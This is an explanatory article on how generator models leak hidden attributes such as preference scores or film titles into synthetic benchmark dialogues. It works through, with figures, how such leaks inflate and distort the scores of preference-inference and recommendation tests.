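# When generated text states the hidden attribute: literal leakage in synthetic dialogues and personas, and how it turns preference tests into number matching

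## What a hidden attribute is and what counts as leaking it

Literal leakage is a fault in tests of how well a language model understands the person it talks to. In many of these tests, one model, the *generator*, receives a description of an invented user and writes that user's side of a conversation. The description includes a *hidden attribute*, which can be a trait, a preference or a number. Another model, the *tested model*, reads the conversation and has to work out the attribute or respond in a way that suits it. Literal leakage occurs when the generator writes the attribute into the conversation in the words of its instructions. The tested model can then score full marks by copying, so the score no longer measures understanding.

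Real chat logs don't record what the user actually preferred, so they give such tests no correct answer to score against. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single history can fit several different sets of preferences. *IP-Dialog* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that hand labelling is expensive and that publishing detailed information about users puts their privacy at risk. Test builders therefore choose the correct answer first and then generate text to fit it.

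### How such a test works

HorizonBench is a typical recent benchmark of this kind. Its software samples a value for each of a simulated user's preferences, such as how the user likes emotional support to be structured. A generator uses those values to write six months of conversation, about 163,000 tokens (word fragments) per user. The tested model sees the conversation but not the values. It then chooses among five candidate replies to a user message. One reply suits the user's current preference, and the other four differ from it only in suiting another value of that preference. The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users. Some preferences change during the six months. For example, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks, but she mentions only the promotion in the conversation, not the new preference.

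Some tests have the model choose a reply, but Peng and colleagues also ask it for the attribute itself. They pick random values for twelve types of attribute, including age, income and the Big Five personality traits, and rule out impossible combinations such as a retired child. GPT-4o then writes the user's history one exchange at a time, with each exchange implicitly reflecting a single attribute, because it had trouble fitting all the attributes into one exchange. After each exchange, GPT-4o checks that the attribute comes through and rewrites the exchange if it does not. An exchange that stated the attribute outright would also pass this check. One score is the share of attribute values the tested model gets right, counting only the attribute types it correctly identified as relevant. Another score grades its answer to the user's question.

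In other tests the conversation happens live. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user has up to three fixed preferences, and the tested model can ask one question per turn. After every turn, a judge model decides whether the tested model's answer satisfies all the preferences. The generator plays the user and writes a new message each turn, so a leak can appear at any point in the conversation.

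### A shopper with a price sensitivity of 7

A simulated shopper might have a price sensitivity of 7 on a scale from 1 (price hardly matters) to 10 (price decides nearly everything). *PrefBench* (2026) has a similar setup, in which an agent negotiates prices with a simulated buyer whose price sensitivity it cannot see. This hidden trait helps determine what the buyer will pay and how readily the buyer walks away. The simulated customers in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) also have a price sensitivity, drawn from four labels ranging from "budget_conscious" to "luxury_expecting".

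The generator's prompt contains the line "price sensitivity: 7/10" and an instruction to write the shopper's opening message. It could write any of these:

| Grade | The shopper's message |
|---|---|
| Value | "I need a laptop for college. On price I'm a 7 out of 10. What would you suggest?" |
| Range | "I need a laptop for college. I'm fairly careful with money. What would you suggest?" |
| Cue | "I need a laptop for college. Is last year's model any cheaper?" |

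A message at the value grade states the attribute itself. A message at the range grade narrows the possibilities. For example, a shopper described as fairly careful with money is probably not a 2, but could be a 6, 7 or 8. A cue makes some values more likely than others without stating anything about the shopper. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) sorts what simulated users reveal into the same three grades, and HorizonBench includes versions of its conversations that differ in how explicitly users express their preferences.

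A little arithmetic shows what a cue asks of the tested model. Suppose, with invented figures, that shoppers at 7 ask about last year's model in 30% of conversations and shoppers at 2 in only 5%. By Bayes' rule, with m for the message,

P(7 | m) / P(2 | m) = (P(m | 7) / P(m | 2)) × (P(7) / P(2)),

so the question makes a 7 six times as likely, relative to a 2, as it was before. To get there the tested model needs some idea of how thrifty and carefree shoppers behave. That knowledge is what the test is after. "I'm a 7 out of 10" requires none of it. On the other hand, no single cue will separate a 7 from an 8, and a builder who scores exact numbers should expect honest text to leave some doubt.

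### The definition

Generated text literally leaks a hidden attribute when it states the attribute's value or label in the words or digits of the generator's prompt, or in a trivial variant of them. A variant is trivial if a lookup table could convert it back to the original. For example, a table could map "7/10", "seven out of ten", "a solid seven", "seven-tenths" and "70 percent" to 7 without any reasoning about shoppers.

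Scales often have labels as well as numbers, and stating a label leaks the attribute just as stating a number does. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) uses a scale of agency, roughly how far a person takes charge. Its prompts describe each level as behaviour. At "very low agency", the character stays reserved, makes no decisions and asks the other person to lead. If a generator working from a scale like this has a persona announce "I'm a high-agency person", it has copied the label. If the persona instead has already rebooked her own cancelled flight and wants to know about the refund, the reader has to infer her agency from her behaviour.

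The least clear case is text that uses the attribute's name. "Price sensitivity matters in this purchase" gives no value, but it reveals to the tested model which trait the test is about, in a phrase few shoppers would use. Adding a degree, as in "I'm quite price-sensitive", gives most of the answer away. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) forbids its simulated users from ever naming a preference or an attribute when they react to the assistant. When counting leaks, it seems sensible to treat the name with a degree as literal leakage and to tally the bare name separately as a warning sign.

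Because the definition refers to the generator's prompt, the same sentence can count as leakage in one test and not in another. If the prompt contained only the number 7, "I'm fairly careful with money" indicates only a range of values. If the prompt explained 7 as "fairly careful with money", the generator has copied its instructions. This happens easily when prompts describe traits in prose. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of retail conversations, the prompt for a price-sensitive buyer includes "You compare prices, ask about deals". A buyer who compares prices supplies cues, but one who writes "I care deeply about price, value-for-money, discounts and hidden costs" has put the prompt's sentence into the first person, without using a number or label. Judging such cases requires both the prompt and the conversation.

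The definition of literal leakage is deliberately narrow. It covers only cases that a string search could find, so it misses an attribute stated fully in other words. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), which tests how agents share and withhold information, uses a much wider rule that counts approximate numbers and paraphrases as disclosure, but not merely naming the topic. That rule suits a test of whether information reached somebody. The narrower definition hardly matters for a number on a scale, since there are few ways to say "7 out of 10" without a seven, but it matters a good deal for a preference in words, because a paraphrase can reveal the answer without literal leakage. Li, Paranjape and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 of their questions, and the models answered 27% and 58% correctly. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the changed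 preference raised those figures by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that never named the value came within 3.6 points of the same result.

### Hard cases

Suppose the hidden attribute is a price sensitivity of 7 and the shopper writes "I have 500 dollars to spend." The sentence is a fairly weak cue, because plenty of people with money to spare set a budget. Real shoppers often write sentences like this, so a filter that deleted every number would make the conversation less lifelike for no gain.

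If the hidden attribute is the budget itself, the same sentence is literal leakage, however natural it sounds. Whether it spoils the test depends on what the test is for. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user holds back details such as a budget until the tested model asks a question that covers them, such as "roughly how much do you want to spend?" The test measures how well the model asks questions, so stating the figure is a fault only when no such question has prompted it. *AcCoRD* (2026) has a comparable rule for simulated shoppers, some of whose preferences are marked "only reveal if mentioned". A reply fails if the shopper brings up such a preference when the assistant has discussed only the general category.

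A simulated user has less reason to state a price sensitivity of 7. People know their budgets, but they don't usually think of themselves as a number on a researcher's scale. Most real customers would give a number if the tested model asked, "from 1 to 10, how much does price matter to you?" *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by having its simulated user answer in ordinary language and never in scalar values. A builder who allows the number should at least report separately the cases where the model asked for it and the cases where the simulated user volunteered it.

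Tsaknakis and colleagues give a borderline example of leakage. The hidden preference is "I avoid spicy foods." The simulated user wants restaurant tips for Mumbai, and when the tested model asks about dietary restrictions, the user answers, "I avoid eating spicy foods entirely." This is literal leakage because it repeats the preference almost word for word, but it is also what a person would say. GPT-4o-mini got this answer with its third question and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B with its fifth, after asking about regional dishes and festivals, which is a real difference between the two models. The example is a valid test of how well a model asks questions, but it would be worthless as a test of inferring a taste from indirect evidence.

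User reactions are similarly hard to classify. Li, Chen and colleagues test whether an assistant can learn how much freedom a user wants to give it. In one session the assistant sends a text message without asking, and the user objects that she wants to see messages to other people before they are sent. Her objection comes close to defining the hidden setting, but they count it as feedback because it responds to something the assistant has just done. They reserve the word leakage for a preference announced or a setting named without such a trigger, and for any mention of an earlier session in the short test sessions used for scoring. Their criterion depends on what prompted the statement, while the definition above depends on its wording. Both are useful, but an item can pass theirs and still be open to string matching, so a builder who adopts it should also check the wording.

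Finally, some labels are ordinary words. A test designer may use "budget-conscious" as an attribute value, but people also describe themselves that way. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, a 2026 study of patent classification, found that half of the real patent documents in its data mention at least one category name, compared with 79 to 91% of the synthetic ones. A label in generated text therefore doesn't prove a fault by itself, but using labels much more often than people do indicates one.

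### Other names, and other things called leakage

The literature has no settled name for this fault. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) warns that a model that can see the class label may leak it into the text. In its example, which is subtler than a copied label, the generator tended to give away the answer "false" by using words like "only" in the question. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) uses the term "information leakage" for leaks by the simulated user. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) uses the same term for details of one character's biography that surface in another character's lines, where rare words make the character easier to identify. Li, Chen and colleagues use the heading "Preference Leakage Control and Audit" for their account, and *PrefIx* (2026) tells its simulated users to avoid "explicit self-disclosure of preference labels".

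"Leakage" also refers to three unrelated problems. Data leakage, or contamination, means that test questions appeared in a model's training data, whereas in literal leakage the test item itself contains the answer. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for judge models that favour a model trained on text from the judge itself or from a closely related model. In privacy research, leakage is the exposure of real people's data. *The Canary's Echo* (2025), for example, measures how much synthetic text reveals about the real records it is based on.

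## Why generators state the value instead of expressing it

A generator that writes "I'm a 7 out of 10 on price" has followed a prompt that asked for text conveying a 7. Four things make this wording more likely. The generator can copy the value from its prompt. A writer who knows the answer tends to write towards it. English doesn't have enough ordinary phrases to distinguish every level of a ten-point scale. Test builders often discard drafts that don't make the attribute clear enough, which favours drafts that state it. Researchers have measured copying directly, and one case study bears on writing towards a known answer. The links between literal leakage and both fine scales and quality checks are inferred from arithmetic and from experiments on related problems.

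### The value is in the prompt

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the price-sensitivity example. It gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Omni, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku a score from 1 to 5 on one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with a definition of a low and a high score. Each model then answered a question about its preferences or outlook in at most five sentences, and was told not to mention its personality traits or its score. Some answers disclosed the traits anyway. The paper mentions this after a comment on Claude 3 Haiku, so it probably means that model, but it gives no rate. The researchers masked or cut these passages. Human annotators also highlighted the words that revealed each trait to them. About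 16% of the language patterns in the generated texts came from the prompts.

Why would a model do this when told not to? The likeliest explanation is that its two instructions conflict. Stating the score is certain to convey it, whereas a cue conveys it only if the reader picks up on it, and the generator never finds out whether the reader did. This is a guess about motive, though a reasonable one. (A ban also has to name what it forbids, which may cause trouble of its own.)

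*When Harry Meets Superman* (Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim, 2025) measured how often rare words from a character's biography reappeared in dialogue. Llama 3.1 8B played film characters and invented ordinary people, each from a five-sentence biography. With the same prompt, the rate was 40.69% before further training and 5.18% after training on film dialogues. The original film dialogues had a rate of 5.84%. Whether a detail in the prompt ends up in the text therefore depends partly on what the model has learned about dialogue. In earlier work, the same group found that training on dialogues that overlap heavily with their biographies produces a model that copies.

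One of their examples pairs a petroleum engineer with a glider pilot who values camaraderie. The untrained version repeated those terms, including "camaraderie", where most people would talk about friendship. The trained version had a practical problem-solver talking to a pilot with engine trouble. The prompt didn't ask for copying or forbid it, and the same is probably true of the prompts in many home-made tests.

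Kaneko and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, a recent model, play users with 24 attributes drawn from US census data. With no ban on disclosure, about 14% of the user's messages in the first session gave the value of an attribute, as did about 21% of the messages that opened a session. These figures are broader than strict leak rates because they include values given in other words, as well as the kind of detail, such as a job or a child, that real people often mention when asking for help.

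Their experiment also suggests a cause of leakage specific to live conversations, where the assistant can prompt the user to disclose a value. After the opening message, 12.1% of user messages gave a value when the assistant had no memory of earlier sessions, and 18.5% did when it had memory. In most of the extra disclosures, the user was confirming something the assistant had brought up. In a preference test, a tested model that asks "so price matters a lot to you, maybe a 7?" may get a yes from a simulated user who would not have volunteered the number.

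Simulated users are also generally more forthcoming than real people. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings from the same year. The first is that simulated users volunteer details before anyone asks, which raises the tested agents' success rates above the human baseline. The second is that real users tend to hold details back until prompted.

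Researchers in other areas have seen the same habit. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a study of demographic personas, had to strip repeated names, pronouns and demographic markers from the generated self-descriptions before analysing them. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* attributes the surplus of category names from its worst generator to prompt-following. The problem is neither new nor limited to language models. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), which paid people to chat in character, warned that they might repeat their profile "even if asked not to".

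### Writing towards a known answer

Price sensitivity is one of many influences on what a real shopper writes, such as a deadline, a favourite brand or a broken laptop. But a generator writes the message to show that trait, so the trait is likely to dominate.

In the invented shopper figures, a question about last year's model raised the odds of a 7 over a 2 sixfold. Suppose a generator told to portray a 7 puts that question into 90% of its conversations and leaves the rate for a 2 at 5%. The question now raises those odds eighteenfold. The text contains no literal leakage, but the test has become much easier than inferring the value from what real customers say, and the generator can give the strongest signal by stating the 7 itself.

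The main evidence comes from *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*. One of its tasks was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a passage and then a question, and was told whether the answer must be true or false. The researchers noticed many questions such as "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?", where "only" suggests that the answer is false. They counted the questions containing "not", "significant", "only", "just", "few" or "little". Then they had the model rewrite each question as if typing it into a search engine, this time without seeing the answer. To measure the effect, they trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 1,000 generated examples and tested it on real ones. The F1 score below runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

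| What the generator received | Loaded questions, before → after rewriting | F1, before → after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| A topic | 230 → 208 | 0.19 → 0.77 |
| One real example | 131 → 74 | 0.38 → 0.74 |
| Three real examples | 90 → 30 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| Five real examples | 57 → 28 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| Neither topic nor example | 11, not rewritten | 0.71, not rewritten |

For comparison, the real data contained 31 loaded questions, and training on 1,000 real examples gave a score of 0.768. Rewriting with the answer hidden brought two of the four methods up to about the level of real data.

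It is less clear whether hiding the answer caused the improvement. With a topic in the prompt, the number of loaded questions barely fell, yet the score quadrupled. With three examples, two thirds of the loaded questions disappeared and the score dropped slightly. The rewriting also changed the style of the questions, and BoolQ's real questions are web queries, so some of the gain may come from sounding more like a search. The generator in the last row was also given the required answer, yet it wrote fewer loaded questions than the real data contains, which is also hard to reconcile with the explanation.

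The case study shows that the wording of generated questions can give away their answers, and that a rewrite by a model that isn't given the answer sometimes fixes this. Testing whether giving the generator the answer causes the problem would require running the same prompt with and without the answer. Despite the risk, *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* recommends generating from a chosen label, because this controls how many examples each label gets. Builders of preference tests have a stronger reason to do so, because the chosen attribute is their answer key.

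### More levels than wordings

A price sensitivity of exactly 7 is hard to express in ordinary language, and a short calculation shows how hard. Identifying one of n equally likely levels takes log₂(n) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half:

log₂(10) = 3.32 bits, log₂(3) = 1.58 bits.

A conversation that shows only whether a shopper's price sensitivity is low, medium or high gives less than half of the information needed to identify the exact level.

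Cues supply information slowly. Suppose the share of shoppers who ask about last year's model rises by five percentage points per level, from 0% at level 1 to 45% at level 10. This agrees with the invented 5% at level 2 and 30% at level 7. Write H(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no event with probability p. Over all ten levels 22.5% of shoppers ask, so the information that the cue gives about the level is

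H(0.225) − average of H(p) over the ten levels = 0.77 − 0.67 = 0.10 bits.

At that rate, a conversation would need at least 33 such cues to settle the level, even if the cues were independent among shoppers at the same level. Stronger cues would lower that number, but a five-sentence message still couldn't fit enough of them. "I'm a 7 out of 10" supplies all 3.32 bits at once. The tested model may need fewer bits, for instance if its only answer options are 2, 5, 7 and 9, but a generator that isn't given those options still has to convey a 7.

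Degree words don't distinguish every value on a fine scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of how models rate texts, attaches verbal labels to its rating scales. For political leaning, it has seven labels, such as "far left", "moderate left" and "slight left", for an 11-point scale and nine for a 21-point one. Readers may not distinguish even these. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically" more time on innovation and had it choose the number. Ten such words produced only five different typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave the same value, and "moderately" gave a lower one. The experiment tested how a model reads these words, not how it writes them, but it suggests that a generator gains little by choosing carefully between "somewhat"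 and "slightly".

Molchanova and colleagues found a similar problem in the text generated for their Big Five experiments. When a text by one of their models failed to show a middle score, it usually came across as showing a high or low one, and they concluded that a simple high-or-low setting makes more sense in prompts. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, put numeric trait values into the prompts of three open models with 8 to 25 billion parameters. The models' scores on personality questionnaires followed the assigned values closely, with correlations mostly above 0.85. Errors were usually smallest on a 10-point scale and larger on scales of 25, 50 or 100 points. The traits were much harder to detect when pairs of these models talked for 20 turns about subjects such as travel or music. Judge models decided which speaker had more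 of a given trait, or whether the two were equal, and were right 35 to 47% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

Some evidence suggests that models can express a requested level. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), the trait levels set in the prompt correlated strongly with those observed in generated social media posts. But a strong correlation needs only roughly the right order across the whole scale, so a 7 can still look like an 8. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tested whether a model could write texts at a requested level of difficulty, out of five. A single prompt missed the level in 68 to 79% of samples, but when a program measured each draft and sent it back for edits, 92.5 to 98.8% reached it, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average. These results suggest that models can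 hit fine levels when software can measure the property, but for price sensitivity a builder has only another model's opinion to go on.

None of these experiments counted how often a generator resorts to stating the digit, so it remains an inference that scarce wording leads to literal leakage. An easy test would be to generate the same shoppers from a three-level and a ten-level prompt and compare the leak rates.

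### Quality checks that favour leaks

Builders have good reason to check that the attribute comes through, since an item with no trace of it has no answer. A common method is to have a second model guess the attribute from the text and to keep the text only if the guess is right. *LexC-Gen* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2024) did this for generated texts with a sentiment or topic label. It relabelled each text with a classifier trained on real examples and discarded those whose new label differed from the intended one. Only 20 to 40% of the texts remained.

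The trouble is that the easiest text to pass is one that states the answer. Suppose that 20% of a generator's drafts leak the value, that leaked drafts pass the check 98% of the time, and that natural drafts pass 40% of the time. All of these figures are illustrative. Then

- leaked drafts that pass: 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.196
- natural drafts that pass: 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.320
- share of leaks among the drafts kept: 0.196 / 0.516 = 38%.

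The check has nearly doubled the leak rate without changing any draft. It multiplies the ratio of leaked to natural drafts by 0.98/0.40, or 2.45. Generating more drafts to replace the rejected ones doesn't help, because the replacements go through the same check.

A stricter check makes things worse, since it rejects more natural drafts and hardly any leaked ones. Keeping the other figures as they are:

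| What the second model has to guess | Natural drafts that pass (illustrative) | Leaks among drafts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 70% | 26% |
| The level, give or take one | 40% | 38% |
| The exact level out of ten | 15% | 62% |

A builder who insists on the exact level, which ordinary language can hardly convey, ends up with a test made mostly of leaks.

The published evidence for this effect is indirect. In question answering, researchers have long filtered generated questions by having a second model answer them and keeping only those for which it gives the intended answer. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) found that such a filter improved the trained model by 7.2 points when the intended answers were also generated, but that it discarded some questions with good answers. According to *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic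 Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), the discarded questions may include difficult ones with valid answers. Neither paper measured literal leakage.

Human reviewers can introduce the same bias if they answer the same question. Peng and colleagues had two people review each of 200 sampled dialogues and judge whether it gave enough information to infer the user's attribute. The reviewers objected to some dialogues where the inference seemed too arbitrary, but a dialogue that stated the attribute would easily have met their criterion. Rewriting failed drafts, as the paper's automatic check does, could raise the leak rate above the 38% in the example, because the simplest way to fix an unclear draft is to state the value.

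## How a preference test turns into number matching

Suppose 40% of the conversations in a finished test state the shopper's price sensitivity, about the rate in the illustrative quality check. How this affects scores depends on the question that follows the conversation. If the tested model has to name the shopper's level, the leaked number is enough to answer correctly. If it has to pick the response that suits the shopper, the leak helps only if a response also contains the number. In both cases, the model can pass by *number matching*, which means finding the same number in the conversation and in an answer option, without inferring anything about the shopper.

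A *matching script* shows how much of the score is available through number matching alone. This simple program searches the conversation for a stated level, compares it with the answer options and guesses when nothing matches. It contains no information about thrift or laptops, so any score above chance comes from leaks.

### Naming the shopper's level

The shopper's message states a 7, and the question asks for the shopper's price sensitivity from 1 to 10. The script copies the 7. It guesses on the 60% of conversations that don't leak, and is right one time in ten:

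0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 46%.

With four answer options, such as 2, 5, 7 and 9, guesses succeed more often and the script scores 55%.

A tested model will do better, but still largely by copying stated numbers. Ordinary language rarely separates a 7 from an 8, so even a good reader might name the exact level in only 30% of the clean conversations. Such a reader would score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58% on the whole test, and more than two thirds of its correct answers would be numbers copied from the text.

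Giving credit for near misses doesn't solve the problem. If all ten levels are equally common, a script that copies any leaked level and otherwise always answers 5 has an average error of 1.5 levels, which a builder could easily mistake for a fair understanding of shoppers. Without any leaks, the same script's average error would be 2.5 levels.

### Choosing between two responses

Now suppose the test offers two responses to the shopper, one written for a 7 and the other for a 2, and the tested model has to choose between them. A generator often writes the responses too, from a prompt that contains the level, so the level can leak there as well: "Since you're a 7 out of 10 on price, I'd start with last year's model."

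A leak in the conversation is no longer enough to answer the item. The script can extract the shopper's 7, but it can't tell which advice suits a 7 unless one of the responses states a level.

| Conversation | Response for a 7 | Response for a 2 | What the script does |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 7 | States 7 | States 2 or nothing | Picks the response that states 7 |
| States 7 | States nothing | States 2 | Rules out the response that states 2 |
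| States 7 | States nothing | States nothing | Guesses |
| States nothing | Anything | Anything | Guesses |

The conversation and at least one response must therefore leak. If each response leaks half the time, and all the leaks are independent, then

- at least one response leaks: 1 − 0.5² = 0.75
- the script can settle the item: 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30
- the script's score: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65%.

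Leaks are unlikely to be independent, because one generator often writes all the text and some of its prompts are more likely to cause leaks than others. If 75% of items still have a leaked response, the script can score anywhere from 57.5% to 70%, depending on how often those items also have a leaked conversation. Adding more responses lowers the script's score but widens its lead over chance. For example, with five responses written for five different levels and the same independent leak rates, it scores about 40%, compared with 20% for guessing.

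A tested model can also use leaks that the script cannot. When the conversation states a level of 7 and neither response states a level, the model only has to identify the thriftier advice, which takes some judgement about laptops but doesn't require it to infer anything about the shopper.

### What happens to the scores

A simple formula describes any test that contains both kinds of item:

observed accuracy = L × accuracy on leaked items + (1 − L) × accuracy on clean items.

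L is the share of items that number matching can settle, so it is 0.40 in the first format and 0.30 in the second. Take the first format and two models that both get 98% of the leaked items right:

| | Clean items | Whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 55% | 0.40 × 98 + 0.60 × 55 = 72.2% |
| Stronger model | 65% | 0.40 × 98 + 0.60 × 65 = 78.2% |

Leakage inflates both scores, by 17 points for the weaker model and 13 for the stronger, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6. When two models do equally well on leaked items, those items add nothing to the gap, so it is always (1 − L) times its size on clean items. A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. If a builder treats the two models' answers as independent samples, they would need a little over twice as many items to detect the 6-point gap as to detect the 10-point gap on a clean test.

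Leaks can even reverse the ranking. Here, the weaker model scores higher overall if it leads by more than 15 points on the leaked items, because 0.40 × 15 equals 0.60 × 10, the stronger model's weighted lead on the other items. Even though copying is easy, the weaker model could gain such a lead if the stronger model gives little weight to a stated 7 and relies on other evidence, or if its design makes poor use of repeated words.

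Leakage also makes the score ambiguous. A result of 78% could come from a model that infers the level in 78% of cases on a clean test, or from one that infers it in only 58% of cases but takes a test where half the items leak. A change of generator can then look like a change in the tested model. If a new generator lowers L from 0.40 to 0.10, the stronger model's score falls from 78.2% to 68.3%, though its ability to infer preferences is unchanged.

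### PersonaChat and its rewritten personas

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, the 2018 paper that introduced the PersonaChat collection of in-character conversations, includes a second version of its test designed to reduce this kind of problem. Crowdworkers, not a generator, wrote the text. Some wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. Others chatted in pairs, each playing one persona, and produced 10,907 conversations. Their instructions told them not to copy the persona trivially, and the software rejected messages that did.

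The tested model receives one speaker's persona and the conversation so far, and has to pick that speaker's next message from 20 candidates. The other 19 candidates come from other conversations, so random guessing is right 5% of the time. The model can see the persona, unlike the shopper's price sensitivity, but the test has a similar weakness to the two-response test because words in the persona can match words in the correct candidate.

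A new group of workers rewrote every persona to make such matches less useful. Each new sentence had to describe "a related characteristic that the same person may have", and the software warned workers who reused a content word. For example, "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". The conversations stayed the same. The table shows each model's share of correct choices, using the best result where the paper tried two kinds of training.

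| Model | No persona | Original persona | Revised persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching baseline | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Starspace | 31.8% | 49.1% | 32.2% |
| Profile Memory | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |
| Key-Value Profile Memory | 34.9% | 51.1% | 35.1% |

The baseline compares texts by the words they share. Its score nearly doubled with the original personas but did not improve with the revised ones. The other three models learn which words have related meanings, but they also lost most of the benefit when the personas were revised. Profile Memory gained 19.1 points from an original persona and only 3.6 from a revised one. The best model beat the baseline by 14.7 points with revised personas but by only 10.1 with originals, the kind of shrinkage the formula predicts.

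Word overlap also affected what the models learned. Profile Memory scored 30.2% on revised personas after training on the originals, slightly worse than with no persona. Training on revised personas raised that to 35.4% and improved its score on the originals from 47.3% to 50.9%. The researchers suggest that revised personas force a model to learn more than word overlap.

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of copied words, because rewriting also removed information. In one persona, "I like to build model spaceships" became "I enjoy working with my hands", which helps much less in recognising a message about spaceships. Separating the two effects would require rewrites that change only the words and keep all the detail.

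Three years later, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Partner Matters!*, tried the same task without the conversation. Given only the speaker's original persona, BERT, a language model from 2018, picked the right message 50.6% of the time. The best model in the table scored almost exactly the same when it also had the conversation. Gu and colleagues took this as evidence that personas are useful for choosing replies. It also means that a high score on this test is poor evidence that a model followed the conversation. Some of BERT's success must come from matching meanings, so the 50.6% doesn't measure copying alone.

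### Simulated film fans who name the film

The best figures on generator leaks come from film recommendation, where the hidden attribute is the film the simulated user wants. The leak is a title rather than a number, but the test works like the first shopper format because the tested model has to name the hidden item.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) built the test, iEvaLM, in *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation*. Earlier tests scored a recommender on fixed conversations between people, so the recommender could not ask questions. In iEvaLM, a language model continues one of those conversations as the user for up to five rounds. Its prompt contains the target film's title and instructions to give information about the film when the recommender asks for preferences or suggests something else, but "never directly tell the target item title". The personality prompts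 of Molchanova and colleagues contain the same conflict between conveying information and concealing it.

The usual score is Recall@10, the share of cases where the target is among the system's first ten suggestions. On ReDial, a collection of film conversations, ChatGPT's Recall@10 rose from 0.174 on fixed conversations to 0.440 in free conversation with the simulated user. Wang and colleagues concluded that the older tests had underestimated ChatGPT.

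Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, reran iEvaLM and found that the simulated user sometimes named the film despite the ban, and that some of the human conversations the test started from already contained the title. They recalculated the scores without the successful conversations that contained a leak, and they built a second simulated user that knew the film's attributes but not its title. The table gives Recall@10 on ReDial for ChatGPT and three older recommenders.

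| System | iEvaLM, all conversations | Without leaks by the simulated user | Without either kind of leak | Simulated user without the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.229 | 0.203 | 0.143 | 0.170 |
| BARCOR | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.205 |
| UniCRS | 0.454 | 0.311 | 0.245 | 0.284 |
| ChatGPT | 0.539 | 0.387 | 0.271 | 0.490 |

Removing both kinds of leak halves ChatGPT's score and nearly halves UniCRS's. KBRD scores higher than BARCOR with the leaks but lower without them. BARCOR's score hardly changes, so it evidently made little use of the leaks.

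The two middle columns probably exaggerate the damage. Dropping only the successful leaked conversations lowers the score even if leaks have no effect, because the leaked failures stay in. For example, if 40 of 100 conversations leaked, and half of both the leaked and unleaked conversations succeeded, dropping the 20 leaked successes would leave 30 successes out of 80, or 37.5% instead of 50%. But the paper's description must be incomplete, because dropping successes can never raise a score, and ChatGPT's Recall@50 on ReDial rose from 0.816 to 0.833 without the leaked human conversations.

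The simulated user without the title gives a fairer comparison, because it keeps every conversation. ChatGPT's score fell only slightly, from 0.539 to 0.490, while UniCRS still lost more than a third of its score. The difference was even larger on Recall@1, which counts only the first suggestion. With the original simulated user, ChatGPT and UniCRS were level at 0.220 and 0.219. With the new one they scored 0.209 and 0.073, a nearly threefold difference that the original test had hidden. Not all of this is due to the missing title, since Zhu and colleagues also gave the new simulated user separate prompts for small talk, questions and recommendations.

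The original iEvaLM results fit the same explanation. They include a second setting, in which the recommender asks about genre, actor or director and a template fills in the answer from the film's attributes, so the answer can't include the title. ChatGPT did even better there than in free conversation, with a Recall@10 of 0.536, so its improvement over the older tests didn't depend on leaks by the simulated user. UniCRS rose only from 0.215 to 0.238 with templates, but reached 0.317 in free conversation. Another possible reason, which Wang and colleagues suggest, is that the older systems were trained on natural conversations rather than question-and-answer exchanges.

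Wang and colleagues checked their simulated user against people. Five annotators played the user in 100 cases, and the four systems ranked in the same order as with the simulated user. But the annotators received the same instructions, including the target titles, so they could have leaked the titles too. The matching rankings therefore don't rule out leakage in both tests.

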